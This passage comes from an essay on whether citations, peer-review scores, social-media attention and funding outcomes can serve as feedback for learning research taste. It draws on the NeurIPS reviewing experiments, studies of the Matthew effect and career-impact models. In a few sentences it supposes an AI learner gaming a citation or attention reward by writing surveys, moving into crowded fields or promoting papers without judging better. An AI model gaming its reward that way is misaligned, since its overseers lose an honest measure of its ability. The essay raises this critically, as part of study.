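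*Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (2025) cites evidence that short citation windows may also underestimate small teams' potential for disruptive work, meaning work that later papers cite instead of the research it built on.

Judging papers by early citations also overrates some of them. Ye and Bornmann (2016), in *"Smart Girls" versus "Sleeping Beauties" in the Sciences*, looked at 166,870 natural science articles from 1980. About 3.4% peaked early and then declined, compared with fewer than 0.1% that were typical sleeping beauties. But their definition of the early-peaking group allowed up to ten citations a year after the peak, so many of these papers were still well cited.

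### Whether citations measure value

Even if early citations predicted late ones perfectly, neither would necessarily measure the value of research. Suppose the correlation is 0.75 between early and late citations, and 0.5 between late citations and value. The correlation between early citations and value could then be anywhere from −0.20 to 0.95. If early citations were related to value only through late citations, the correlation would be 0.75 × 0.5, or about 0.38, which corresponds to a pairwise accuracy of 62%.

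Nobody can measure the 0.5 directly because the quality of research is unobservable, which Traag (2022), in *Citation models and research evaluation*, calls the fundamental problem of research evaluation. There are good reasons to think that citations are an imperfect measure of value. Papers in fast-growing fields tend to get more citations. Some ideas, like the Nash equilibrium in game theory, become so familiar that people use them without citing the original paper. Church and colleagues add that surveys, datasets and software tools often get more citations than original discoveries, while a paper that settles a question may get few because nobody needs to follow it up. Tools and datasets may deserve their citations because they help other people make progress, but a citation count doesn't distinguish that contribution from a discovery.

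Some of the persistence in citations may also come from the authors rather than the work. For papers at top AI conferences, *Beyond Content* (2025) found correlations of up to 0.397 between authors' positions in the collaboration network and their papers' citation ranks. These correlations don't show whether well-connected authors get more citations for the same work or are well connected because their work is better. If connections bring citations, they would raise both early and late counts, making early citations look like a better guide to value than they are.

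Traag also warns that using an indicator can invalidate it. Stegehuis and colleagues excluded the lengths of a paper and its reference list from their forecasts because researchers could easily inflate them, and authors' past citations because success would then reinforce itself. A learner rewarded for early citations could similarly raise its score by writing surveys and moving into crowded, growing fields, without getting better at judging which problems are worth solving.

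## What review scores and online attention say about later impact

Early citations take a year or two to become useful, but review scores arrive within months. They are also a large written record of people judging research before its long-run value is known. Reviewers have an easier job than someone choosing a project, because they can see the results. A learner could use review scores as feedback if a different group of reviewers would give similar scores, and if they predict later impact.

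### The 2014 NeurIPS experiment

Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, revisit a test of the first condition that they ran as program chairs of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. In 2014 they sent about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions to two independent committees, with the reviewers split at random. Both committees reached a decision on 166 papers:

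| | Committee 1 accepted | Committee 1 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepted | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 2 rejected | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 26%. Two committees accepting the same numbers at random would have disagreed on about 39%. Each committee accepted only about half of the papers that the other accepted, although with so few papers the true figure could be from 38% to 64%. They agreed more about rejections, with each committee rejecting more than 80% of the papers that the other rejected, compared with about 74% by chance.

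To find out where the disagreement came from, Cortes and Lawrence split each score into three parts:

score = shared quality of the paper + offset of the reviewer + individual opinion

The offset is how generous or harsh a reviewer is overall. Each reviewer scored several papers and each paper had several reviewers, so the model can separate a reviewer's harshness from a paper's weakness. Fitting it to about 6,000 scores gave variances of 1.28 for shared quality, 0.24 for the offset and 1.27 for individual opinion. Calibrating the scores removes the offset, and individual opinion then accounts for 1.27/(1.28 + 1.27), or about half, of the remaining variance. "Shared quality" is whatever the reviewers' judgments have in common, which could include a prejudice they all hold. Individual opinion isn't necessarily error, since reviewers can reasonably disagree about what counts as novel.

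The model implies a correlation of 0.50 between two single reviewers of the same paper. Averaging three reviewers should cancel much of the individual opinion and raise the correlation between committees to 1.28/(1.28 + 1.27/3), or 0.75. But the committees' average scores correlated only 0.55, with a standard error of 0.065. Cortes and Lawrence treat this as a match for the 0.50, but 0.50 is the prediction for single reviewers, so the real committees seem to have agreed less than the model predicts. Their simulation of acceptance decisions also overestimated agreement, predicting that a second committee would accept about 63% of the first committee's choices when the observed share was half.

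A correlation of 0.55 means that if one committee's average score for a paper is two points above the norm, another committee would on average score it only about 1.1 points above.

### Seven years of citations

Even consistent scores would be poor feedback if they were unrelated to later impact. Cortes and Lawrence therefore looked up the citation counts of all 414 accepted papers seven years later and compared the logarithm of each count with three scores from 2014. Reviewers had rated each paper's quality from 1 to 10, said whether it might have a major impact, and rated their confidence in their own review.

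| Score | Papers | Correlation with log citations | Pairwise accuracy | Correlation between the two committees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 414 accepted | 0.05 | 52% | 0.55 |
| Potential impact | 414 accepted | 0.16 | 55% | 0.27 |
| Reviewer confidence | 414 accepted | 0.25 | 58% | 0.39 |
| Quality | 680 rejected | 0.22 | 57% | 0.55 |

(The committee correlations come from the papers that both committees reviewed, whether accepted or not.)

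Among accepted papers, the quality score barely predicted later citations, even though the committees agreed on it more than on any other score. The reviewers' confidence score predicted citations best. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clear writing makes reviewers more confident and also attracts citations, but they thought of this after seeing the result and didn't test it.

They could trace 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers, 427 of them to other journals and conferences. Among these 680, higher quality scores did go with more citations, with a correlation of 0.22. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. The 584 untraced papers probably include many that were never published or cited. If those also had low scores, the correlation among all rejected papers would be higher than 0.22.

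### Range restriction

Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying weak papers but poor at identifying strong ones. Srinivasan and Morgenstern (2021), in *Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review*, suggest that the near-zero correlation between accepted papers' scores and their citations more likely results from range restriction. Nearly all accepted papers have high scores, so the remaining differences in score are small compared with everything else that affects citations. Similarly, height strongly affects who becomes a professional basketball player but is a poor guide to which professionals score most.

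The size of the effect is easy to work out. Suppose that scores and log citations both have variance 1 and correlation r across all submissions. Log citations are then r times the score, plus independent noise with variance 1 − r². If selection shrinks the standard deviation of the scores from 1 to u, the correlation among the selected papers becomes

r′ = ru / √(r²u² + 1 − r²)

For the top quarter of a normal distribution, u is about 0.49, and for the other three quarters it is about 0.73. So if the correlation across all submissions is 0.30, it shrinks to 0.15 among accepted papers and 0.22 among rejected ones.

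The figure for rejected papers matches what Cortes and Lawrence found. The observed 0.05 for accepted papers is about two standard errors below the predicted 0.15. Reviewers may therefore really be worse at ranking strong papers, but the evidence for this is much weaker than it appears from the raw figures. Range restriction also makes the quality score look worse than the other two, because the committees selected papers mainly on quality.

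The quality score is still not useful for choosing among accepted papers. Researchers often face a similar choice, because the ideas they seriously consider have already survived a first round of criticism. Judgment that is moderately good across all ideas may be barely better than chance among those that remain.

Adding reviewers to average out their disagreements would make review scores only slightly better at predicting citations. If the average score of one committee correlates 0.30 with log citations and 0.55 with the average score of another committee, then the average of an unlimited number of reviewers would correlate 0.30/√0.55, or about 0.40, with log citations. That would raise the accuracy of picking the more cited of two papers from 60% to 63%.

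### The 2021 repeat

Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, repeated the 2014 experiment at NeurIPS 2021, which had more than five times as many submissions. Two committees, unaware of the experiment, reviewed the same 882 papers. They disagreed on 23% of them, compared with 35% expected by chance, and as in 2014, each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. The larger sample makes it unlikely that the 2014 result was a fluke, and the results show no clear sign that the conference's growth had made decisions more arbitrary.

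The committees disagreed most about the very best papers. One picked 29 papers for talks or other special attention and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists. If awards and prizes are as inconsistent, it will be hard to learn strategic taste from them. Some of the disagreement may be legitimate, because the people choosing talks also consider how many attendees would be interested.

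Discussion hardly helped the committees agree. Their average scores correlated at 0.575 before authors responded and reviewers conferred, and at 0.586 afterwards. Co-authors who had written several papers together disagreed about which was better around a third of the time, so even people who know the work well can disagree about its quality.

More recent reviews may be noisier. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, modelled the first-round ratings at ICLR, another large machine learning conference. They estimate that the correlation between two reviewers' underlying judgments of a paper fell from 0.27 in 2023 to 0.19 in 2027, while the number of reviewed papers grew from 4,833 to 40,458. In their simulations, the chance of rejection for a paper in the top tenth rose from one in eight to one in four. Up to 2025, reviewers of the same paper disagreed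 no more than before, but papers' scores had bunched together near the acceptance threshold. Most of the loss of reliability in 2027 came from fewer reviews per paper and a coarser rating scale.

Arbuzov and colleagues also simulated the score changes that usually follow discussion, without giving the reviewers new information about the papers. The reviewers agreed more, but the accepted papers were worse. A learner should therefore be careful about treating a panel's final consensus as several independent opinions.

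### Conference scores and citations since 2014

Several studies have compared review scores with citations for papers submitted to later conferences. *An Open Review of OpenReview* (Tran, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2020) covers all the papers submitted to ICLR 2020, whose reviews are public even for rejected papers. *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* (Hoepner, Eshuijs and colleagues, 2025) covers only accepted papers with at least one citation. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) covers 126 papers submitted to ICLR 2025 and their citations over 17 months.

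| Conference | Study | All | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2014 | Cortes and Lawrence | – | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| ICLR 2020 | Tran and colleagues | 0.46 | 0.17 (posters only) | 0.22 |
| ICLR 2018–2023 | Hoepner and colleagues | – | 0.15 | – |
| NeurIPS 2021–2023 | Hoepner and colleagues | – | 0.09 to 0.10 | – |
| ICLR 2025 | Huang and Zhou | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.41 |

Huang and Zhou's correlations are higher than the rest partly because they took equal numbers of papers from most score levels. Papers with very high or very low scores therefore make up far more of their sample than of a real conference, which raises the correlation, the opposite effect to range restriction. Their separate correlations for accepted and rejected papers are also imprecise, because they are based on only 74 and 34 papers. The figures from Hoepner and colleagues are more typical of accepted papers,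 and their 0.15 for ICLR is about what a correlation of 0.30 across all submissions would produce among accepted papers.

Acceptance brings publicity, so high scores may partly cause the citations they appear to predict. Tran and colleagues think this explains most of the 0.46 correlation they found across all papers. If a quarter of papers were accepted, range restriction alone would shrink that correlation to about 0.25 among accepted papers and 0.35 among rejected ones. The observed correlations are lower, which is consistent with an effect of publicity. But they could also be lower because area chairs, who make the final decisions, noticed strengths that the scores didn't reflect.

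Studying only rejected papers avoids this problem, because none of them got the publicity. Haining Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, ranked 10,625 papers that ICLR rejected between 2017 and 2024 by average review score. The highest-scoring papers, a group one-tenth the size of the accepted set, averaged 6.6 percentile points higher in citations after two years than a random draw of rejected papers (95% interval 4.1 to 8.7). For the top 1%, the advantage was 10.7 points. So the scores contain some information about impact, although Wang could not find citation records for three in ten of the papers.

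Wang mainly asked whether one enthusiastic reviewer on an unconvinced panel sees something the others miss. Some funders give reviewers a "golden ticket" to rescue such a proposal. Papers with a lone supporter did no better than the random draw once Wang accounted for the average score. This result is about average citations, but people usually defend golden tickets as a way to find rare breakthroughs.

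Authors may predict the impact of their own papers better than reviewers do. In *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*, Su, Collina and colleagues (2025) asked authors at the ICML 2023 conference to rank their own submissions before review. Over about the next 16 months, the accepted papers that authors had ranked highest averaged 27 citations, and those they had ranked lowest averaged 14. Sorting the same authors' papers by final review score gave a smaller gap, 26 against 18, which could have been chance. Of the 22 papers with more than 150 citations, 17 were an author's first choice, and 14 had the highest initial review score among an author's papers. That difference is modest, and first places were not rare, since 797 authors ranked only 1,527 papers. Authors may also promote their favourites more, although the result held after controlling for self-citations and for how early a preprint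 appeared.

Citation counts may also be the wrong test for work that changes a field's direction. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) compared ICLR scores with a measure of disruption based on citation patterns and found practically no relationship. The most disruptive tenth included 10.3% of rejected papers and 9.5% of accepted ones. Either reviewers can't recognise disruptive work or the measure doesn't capture it well, and this comparison doesn't show which.

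### Medical journals and grant panels

Biomedicine shows a similar pattern. *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping* (Siler, Lee and Bero, 2015) followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals. Manuscripts that editors rejected without review later got fewer citations than those they sent to reviewers, so the editors' quick judgments had some value. Yet the journals rejected the 14 manuscripts that were later cited most, 12 of them without review. Journals this selective would reject most of the top 14 even if they chose at random, so the result doesn't show that the editors were worse than chance.

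*The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* reaches a more favorable conclusion about journals. Papers that another journal had rejected got about 40% as many citations as the median paper in the journal that eventually published them.

Grant scores come closer to measuring strategic taste, because reviewers judge a project before anyone has done it. *Big names or big ideas* (Li and Agha, 2015) studied more than 130,000 grants that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded between 1980 and 2008. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations, 19% fewer high-impact publications and 14% fewer follow-on patents. The relationship persisted after controlling for the applicant's track record and institution, so it is less likely that panels were only rewarding fame.

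Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the same data and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores in the best 20 percentiles, because the NIH now seldom funds grants with worse scores. Among these, scores explained about 1% of the variation in citations. If one grant were drawn from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, choosing the one with the better score would identify the more-cited grant 54% of the time. Of the grants with the best possible score, 17% produced no citations.

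Range restriction explains part of the conflict. Li and Agha's data included grants with scores beyond the 40th percentile, where panels could separate promising proposals from flawed ones. But most of their grants were also in the best 20 percentiles, so the choice of statistic probably matters too. A 15% drop in citations is a fall of 0.16 in their natural logarithm. If the standard deviation of log citations were 1.5 (a made-up but plausible figure), the correlation would be about 0.11, which explains only about 1% of the variance. An average difference can therefore be large enough to matter to an agency funding thousands of grants but almost useless for predicting a single grant's outcome.

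Both studies also lack outcomes for proposals that the NIH turned down. Temporary stimulus funding allowed a partial check. According to Wang's review, one NIH institute used this money to fund 165 grants that had missed its usual cutoff, and their citation impact per dollar was statistically indistinguishable from that of 458 grants that had met the cutoff. The 165 grants were near misses rather than a random sample of rejected proposals, so they don't show how well panels screen out the weakest ones.

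### Promotion on social media

Online attention arrives even sooner than reviews, often within days, and is associated with citations. *The Patterns and Impact of Social Media Exposure of Journal Publications* examined 1,666 gastroenterology articles. Articles tweeted by the journals' official accounts averaged 36.9 citations, compared with 27.4 for the others. But the journals may have chosen to tweet their most interesting articles.

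Randomised trials can test whether online attention increases citations. In *Controlled experiment finds no detectable citation bump from Twitter promotion*, scientists with large followings took five articles from the same journal and month, tweeted one at random and left the other four as controls. They did this ten times for each of 11 journals. Immediately after the tweets, people downloaded the chosen articles 2.6 to 3.9 times as often as the controls. Three years later, the chosen articles still had about twice as many tweets, but no detectable advantage in citations.

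*A randomized controlled trial of social media promotion in neurosurgical publishing* tested a weaker intervention, a single post from a journal's official account, on 177 articles. The post had no significant effect on website visits, downloads or citations. After two years, the promoted articles averaged 5.4 citations and the controls 7.1. The estimate of that difference is imprecise, but the data make a citation gain of more than about a sixth unlikely.

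These trials tested one or a few posts about life science and medical papers. They can't rule out an effect from the much heavier promotion a famous laboratory can give a machine learning paper, or from acceptance at a major conference, which adds prestige as well as publicity.

If attention of this kind doesn't cause citations, the correlation between them must come from something else, such as an interesting topic, good work or well-known authors. Spontaneous attention could then be a weak but useful early signal for a learner that only observes it. But as with early citations, rewarding a learner for attention would encourage it to promote its papers instead of choosing better problems.

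## Luck and cumulative advantage in which research succeeds

The tweets in those trials brought no detectable gain in citations, but an author's earlier success might. Merton (1968), in *The Matthew Effect in Science*, argued that well-known scientists get more recognition than unknown ones for comparable work. In his account, readers may judge the same paper more favourably when they respect its author. Reputation also attracts money, students and equipment, which can make the author's later papers better. Either way, someone who judges a choice of problem by how well the paper did may mistake the effect of the author's reputation for evidence that the choice was good.

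A large difference in reputation may reflect little difference in ability. Merton's example was the French Academy, which has only 40 seats. The person who would have been the 41st member may be as good as the 40th but gets none of the prestige of membership.

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price turned the idea that success breeds success into a statistical model in *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes* (1976). Under cumulative advantage, each success raises the chance of another, but a lack of success does not lower it.

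### Two equal papers

Suppose two equally good papers start with one citation each, and each new citation goes to one of them with probability proportional to its current count. (Mathematicians usually describe this as drawing coloured balls from an urn and adding another ball of the same colour after each draw.) Each paper is equally likely to get the first new citation. Whichever paper gets it then has two of the three citations, so its chance of getting the next one is 2/3.

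The probability of any one order in which paper A gets k of n new citations is the product of the chances at each step. The numerators are 1, 2, …, k for A and 1, 2, …, n − k for B, and the denominators are 2, 3, …, n + 1, so the product is k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!. There are n!/[k!(n − k)!] such orders, so the probability that A gets exactly k of the new citations is 1/(n + 1), whatever k is.

Every split is therefore equally likely. After 99 new citations, a split of 99 to 0 is as likely as 50 to 49. In the long run, there is a 40% chance that one paper has at least four times as many citations as the other. The totals don't reflect merit, because the two papers were equally good.

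The same process can make early citations look like a good guide. After n new citations, the correlation between paper A's share so far and its eventual share is √(n/(n + 2)), which is 0.89 at n = 8. So high correlations between early and late citations in real data do not by themselves show that either count measures merit.

Real papers differ in merit. Suppose paper A is 10% better, meaning each of its citations counts as 1.1 in the draw. Its share of citations then approaches 100%, but very slowly. When the two papers have 200 citations between them, A is ahead only about 61% of the time.

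### Eight histories of the same songs

Nobody can rerun the history of a scientific field to see how often the same papers would succeed. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, did the equivalent for pop songs. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly from a website for teenagers, to listen to songs by 48 unknown bands, rate them and download any they liked. One group saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others also saw how many times earlier participants had downloaded each song.

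The experimenters randomly divided this second group into eight "worlds". Each world started with no downloads and kept its own count, so the same songs gained popularity separately in each. They measured a song's quality by its share of downloads in the group that saw no counts.

They ran the experiment twice, first with the songs in a grid in random order, then with the songs in a single column with the most downloaded at the top, which made popularity harder to ignore.

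In both experiments, downloads were spread less evenly across songs in all eight worlds than in the group that chose independently, and the inequality was greater in the second experiment. Success was also less predictable in the worlds, since a song's share of downloads differed more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group. Every world had the same songs and the same type of participant, so nobody could have predicted these differences by studying the songs more closely.

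Better songs still did better on average. The best rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. The middling songs varied most in rank, and the best songs varied most in their share of downloads. If research works in a similar way, success can help a learner tell very good projects from very bad ones. It is much less informative about the many projects in between, or about how much better one excellent project is than another.

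In a follow-up experiment, *Leading the Herd Astray*, 12,207 participants saw download counts that reversed the songs' true popularity. For most songs the false popularity became real, although the very best songs eventually recovered.

Social influence should affect papers less than songs, because a researcher who builds on a method that doesn't work will usually find out, while downloading a bad song has no consequences. On the other hand, Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be stronger outside the laboratory, where critics and marketing add to it. Its strength in science has to be measured there.

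### The effect of an author's name

A famous scientist's papers may do well because they are better or because their author is famous. To separate the two explanations, Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2012), in *Matthew*, studied biomedical scientists who became investigators of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a prestigious appointment that brings a large research budget. They looked only at papers published before the appointment, which it could not have improved. They paired each paper with one from the same journal and year by a scientist who had won an early-career prize but not this appointment. The two papers had nearly identical citation records up to the time of the appointment.

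The effect was small overall, and papers published two or more years before the appointment showed no clear boost. Papers from the year before got 24 extra citations over the next ten years, compared with an average of 68 for the matched papers, which is enough to move a paper from the 72nd to the 81st percentile. The boost was about twice as large in less prestigious journals, and it appeared mainly for papers on newer topics or papers that drew on other fields. So reputation seems to matter most when readers have little other evidence of a paper's quality. Unfortunately, researchers also most need reliable feedback on new and unusual work.

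*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) found a much larger effect in peer review. The study used a finance paper by two of its co-authors, Vernon Smith (a Nobel laureate in economics) and Sabiou Inoua (an early-career researcher at the same institute). A journal editor sent each reviewer the manuscript with Smith's name, Inoua's name or no name on it. The main comparison uses 313 reviewers who agreed to review the paper before seeing any name.

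| Name on the manuscript | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 65% | 10% |
| None | 48% | 24% |
| Smith | 23% | 59% |

Reviewers who saw Smith's name were also more likely to agree that the information was new and that the data supported the conclusions. A learner therefore couldn't avoid the bias by using reviewers' detailed judgments instead of their verdicts.

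That study used a single paper and an extreme contrast between an author with 54,000 citations and one with 42. Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021) tested a milder contrast in *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*. They asked 4,147 scientists in six disciplines to rate abstracts, varying the author's country and university, and found only weak evidence of bias. An author's fame may still influence reviewers a great deal, even if the university's prestige has little effect.

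### Just above and below a funding line

Early luck can also affect who gets the money to do more research. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) compared young scientists in the Netherlands whose grant applications scored just above the funding line with those whose applications scored just below it. The scores were so close that chance largely decided who won.

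Of the applicants who narrowly won an early grant, 26% later won a mid-career grant, compared with 10% of those who narrowly missed. After eight years, the winners had received about €180,000 more in later funding, not counting the original €250,000. Winning the early grant also raised the chance of becoming a full professor from 19% to 28%. Yet it produced no detectable increase in publications or citations, so the winners' later success doesn't seem to come from having done better work in the meantime.

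Part of the gap came from people's decisions about whether to apply for the mid-career grant. Among the narrow winners, 59% applied, compared with 40% of the near misses. Among applicants, about 44% of the narrow winners were successful, compared with 25% of the near misses. If the near misses had applied as often as the winners and still succeeded 25% of the time, about 15% of them would have won a grant, which would have closed roughly 30% of the gap.

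The Dutch effect may be unusually large. Traag, Brady and colleagues (2025), in *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, repeated the analysis with 109,624 applications to six funders in Europe and North America. Among all applicants, 26% of early winners and 15% of the others got later funding. Among applicants near the funding line, the figures were 20% and 18%, which suggests that most of the overall gap reflects differences between the applicants. The rest came mainly from winners applying more often, and there was no consistent sign that reviewers favoured them. Giving up after a rejection can also make research taste harder to learn, because a scientist who stops applying may never find out how their next ideas would have done.

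Near misses can also lead to the opposite mistake. Wang, Jones and Wang (2019), in *Early-career setback and future career impact*, followed junior scientists whose NIH grant applications scored just above or below the funding cutoff. Over the next five years, 16.1% of the papers by scientists who narrowly missed funding were among the most-cited 5% of their field and year, compared with 13.3% of the papers by those who narrowly won it. But a near miss also raised the chance of permanently leaving the NIH system by about 13 percentage points, and the comparison includes only the scientists who stayed.

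To correct for the difference in dropout rates, they removed enough weak performers from the winners to equalise the rates, and the near misses still did better. Traag and colleagues argue that this correction isn't enough, because rejected scientists may reapply mainly when their recent papers are doing well. When they compared everyone near the line, whether or not they had reapplied, they found no clear difference in citation impact. A learner who studied only the survivors could wrongly conclude that rejection makes people better at research.

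### Separating skill from luck over a career

If luck varies from paper to paper while skill persists, a long publication record should help separate the two. Sinatra, Wang and colleagues built a model on this idea in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (2016), measuring a paper's impact by its citations after ten years.

Sinatra and colleagues found that a scientist's most-cited paper was equally likely to be anywhere in the sequence of their papers. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for his first paper, while John Fenn won one for work he published late in life, after Yale had forced him to retire. Most scientists have their biggest success in the first 20 years of their career because they publish more papers in those years. The pattern stayed the same when Sinatra and colleagues shuffled the papers within each career.

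This could mean that success is pure luck, and that productive scientists simply have more chances. But in that case scientists with similar numbers of papers would have similar records, and they don't. Scientists whose other papers are well cited also tend to have more successful best papers. The model therefore gives each scientist i a stable factor Q and each paper α a random draw p:

impact of paper α = Qᵢ × p_α

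Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the variances can be compared. The variance was 0.21 for log Q and 0.93 for log p, so persistent differences between scientists account for about 18% of the variance in log impact, and the other 82% comes from variation from paper to paper. If the logarithms are natural, a scientist one standard deviation above average in Q gets about 1.6 times as many citations per paper, while a paper one standard deviation above average in p gets about 2.6 times as many.

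Comparing one paper from each of two scientists would identify the scientist with the higher Q about 64% of the time, based on the conversion from correlation to pairwise accuracy, and comparing more papers would do better. So a persistent difference between people can eventually be detected even when luck dominates any single outcome.

Q does not measure research taste, however. The model assumes that everyone draws p from the same distribution, as if all scientists chose their projects at random. Someone who consistently picks better problems would therefore have a high Q, but so would someone who carries out ordinary ideas unusually well.

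In the model, Q is also constant over a career. If that is right, scientists don't get better with experience at producing well-cited papers, which would be some evidence against the view that people slowly learn taste from outcomes. They may do most of their learning before their first papers, or their judgment may improve while something else that affects citations gets worse.

*Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) disputes that Q is constant. It describes periods when a person's impact is well above their usual level, and models them as temporary rises in Q. According to *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers* (2026), such streaks start at random points in a career and tend to follow a period of exploration. If Q rises and falls, an average over a whole career would hide the difference between periods of better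 and worse work.

### What the stable factor measures

Averaging over many papers removes only the luck that changes from one paper to the next. A post at a famous institution can help every paper a scientist writes, so it would raise Q just as skill does. Averaging over more papers would give a more precise estimate of skill and advantage combined, but it would not separate them. Sinatra has said Q reflects how the scientific community perceives someone's output, which may depend on their institution, location and gender. The 2026 study of open-source software careers likewise interprets the stable factor as positional advantage rather than ability.

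*Success in creative careers depends little on product quality* (Simkin, 2020) goes further and suggests that any ability behind a high Q is more likely to be a talent for marketing. Simkin points out that when *Success and luck in creative careers* (Janosov, Battiston and Sinatra, 2019) extended the model to books and films, popularity barely correlated with ratings (0.02 for books and 0.15 for films). For scientists, he estimates a correlation of only 0.19 between a high Q and winning a Nobel Prize.

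That figure makes Q look worse than it is, because Nobel laureates are rare. In Simkin's reconstruction of the data, a cutoff low enough to include all 25 laureates also includes 734 of about 2,890 other scientists. Every laureate therefore outranked about three quarters of the others, so a randomly chosen laureate would have a higher Q than a randomly chosen other scientist at least roughly 75% of the time. This doesn't prove that Q measures ability, since fame may influence prize committees too.

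*Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) offers an explanation of scientific impact that does not rely on differences in talent. It cites evidence that researchers copy about 80% of their citations from other papers' reference lists. The original model of random copying did not fit the careers that Sinatra and colleagues studied, but simulations of an updated version gave results similar to theirs. If a model with no differences in talent can fit the same data, the Q model's fit is not strong evidence that its stable factor is talent.

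The career data count against a large snowball effect from a single success. If a scientist's biggest hit greatly boosted their later work, papers after the hit should have more citations than those before it. Sinatra and colleagues found no discernible difference in average citations before and after the hit, which fits the modest effect that Azoulay and colleagues measured. But an advantage present from the start, such as a famous supervisor, would not show up in this comparison.

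### Reputation and budgets in AI research

In machine learning, laboratories as well as individual researchers have these advantages. A well-known laboratory can draw attention to a paper through its name and its researchers' social media accounts. It can also pay for larger experiments and more tuning, and the hardware it owns may suit some ideas better than others.

Major machine learning conferences hide authors' names from reviewers, which should prevent much of the bias that Huber and colleagues found. But a preprint or the size of the experiments can reveal the authors, and readers deciding whether to cite or use the work see the names anyway.

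There is less causal evidence on machine learning, where better-connected authors' higher citation counts may partly reflect better work. Azoulay and colleagues' results suggest that reputation would matter most for recent papers on unfamiliar ideas, and many machine learning preprints fit that description.

A laboratory's advantages could mislead a learner about which problems to choose. Suppose that projects succeed 40% of the time at rich, famous laboratories and 10% of the time elsewhere, whatever the topic. Suppose also that famous laboratories carry out 80% of the projects on new architectures but only 20% of those on data selection.

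| Topic | Success at famous laboratories | Success elsewhere | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| New architectures | 40% | 10% | 34% |
| Data selection | 40% | 10% | 16% |

A learner who sees only topics and outcomes will conclude that working on architectures more than doubles the chance of success. Comparing projects within the same kind of laboratory prevents this mistake, so it matters that the citation-trained judge in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* still improved when the papers were matched on author and institution.

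Matching papers by laboratory has two weaknesses. First, budgets vary within a laboratory, and its leaders may give the most computing power to ideas they already believe in. Those ideas then do better, which appears to confirm the leaders' judgment. Second, if a laboratory became famous because it chose good problems, comparing its papers only with one another hides the taste that made it successful, which is part of what a learner needs to see.

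A company that runs its own research could reduce the confounding by hiding who proposed each project and allocating some of its computing budget at random among the plausible ones. With automated researchers, it could also give the same idea to several independent teams with equal budgets, like the parallel worlds in the music experiment. The spread in their results would show how much depends on luck in carrying out the idea, but not how much depends on luck in whether other researchers adopt it, because there is only one research community and its history can't be rerun.

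## How many outcomes a learner needs

Luck mostly averages out for a learner who sees many outcomes. Simple statistics give a rough estimate of how many are enough, and for strategic taste that number is usually far more than one person will ever see.

### Comparing two ways of choosing projects

Suppose one way of choosing projects, such as asking practitioners what slows them down, leads to a success 15% of the time. Another, such as extending recent prize-winning papers, does so 10% of the time. To tell two success rates p₁ and p₂ apart, a learner needs n projects of each kind, where

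n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

and p̄ is the average of the two rates. The 1.96 keeps the chance of seeing a difference that isn't there to 5%. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, which statisticians call 80% power. *Outcome measurements in orthopedic*, a guide for surgeons, applies the formula to two treatments for broken ankles, after which 5% and 10% of patients need another operation, and gets 433 patients for each. For 15% against 10%, it gives 686 projects for each method, or about 1,370 in total.

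A researcher who finishes one project every two years would need about 2,700 years, while a system that runs 100 one-day experiments in parallel would need a week for each method. Large internet companies already work at this pace, starting more than 100 new experimental treatments every working day, according to *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022).

This comparison favours the system by assuming that the experiments succeed or fail independently, that one day is long enough to recognise a success, and that a method that picks good one-day experiments also picks good two-year projects. The last assumption is the most doubtful, because the system may learn a lot about small experiments without learning anything about research directions.

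Even millions of quick outcomes may be too few to detect an effect on the measure that matters most. *Trustworthy A/B Patterns and the Winner’s Curse* (2026) reports eight tests of website changes, with a median of 2.4 million users per test. The tests still lacked the power to detect, within a practical length of time, effects on revenue per user or on the share of users who bought something.

The comparison is also a little unfair to the researcher, because the 5% and 80% thresholds suit someone who wants to publish a claim. A researcher choosing the next project can go with whichever method has the better record so far. If they toss a coin when the records are equal, they will pick the better method 52.5% of the time after one project of each kind, 63% after ten and 86% after a hundred. Ten of each would take a 40-year career, so a researcher can learn only a little this way. Larger differences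 are easier to find. Telling 30% from 10% at the original thresholds takes only 62 projects of each kind, which a group of 30 people working at the same rate could finish in a little over eight years.

### The cost of noise in bits

Information theory gives another way to measure the cost of noise. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A label that says which of two projects is better would carry one bit if it were always right. If it is right with probability a, it carries

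1 + a log₂(a) + (1 − a) log₂(1 − a) bits.

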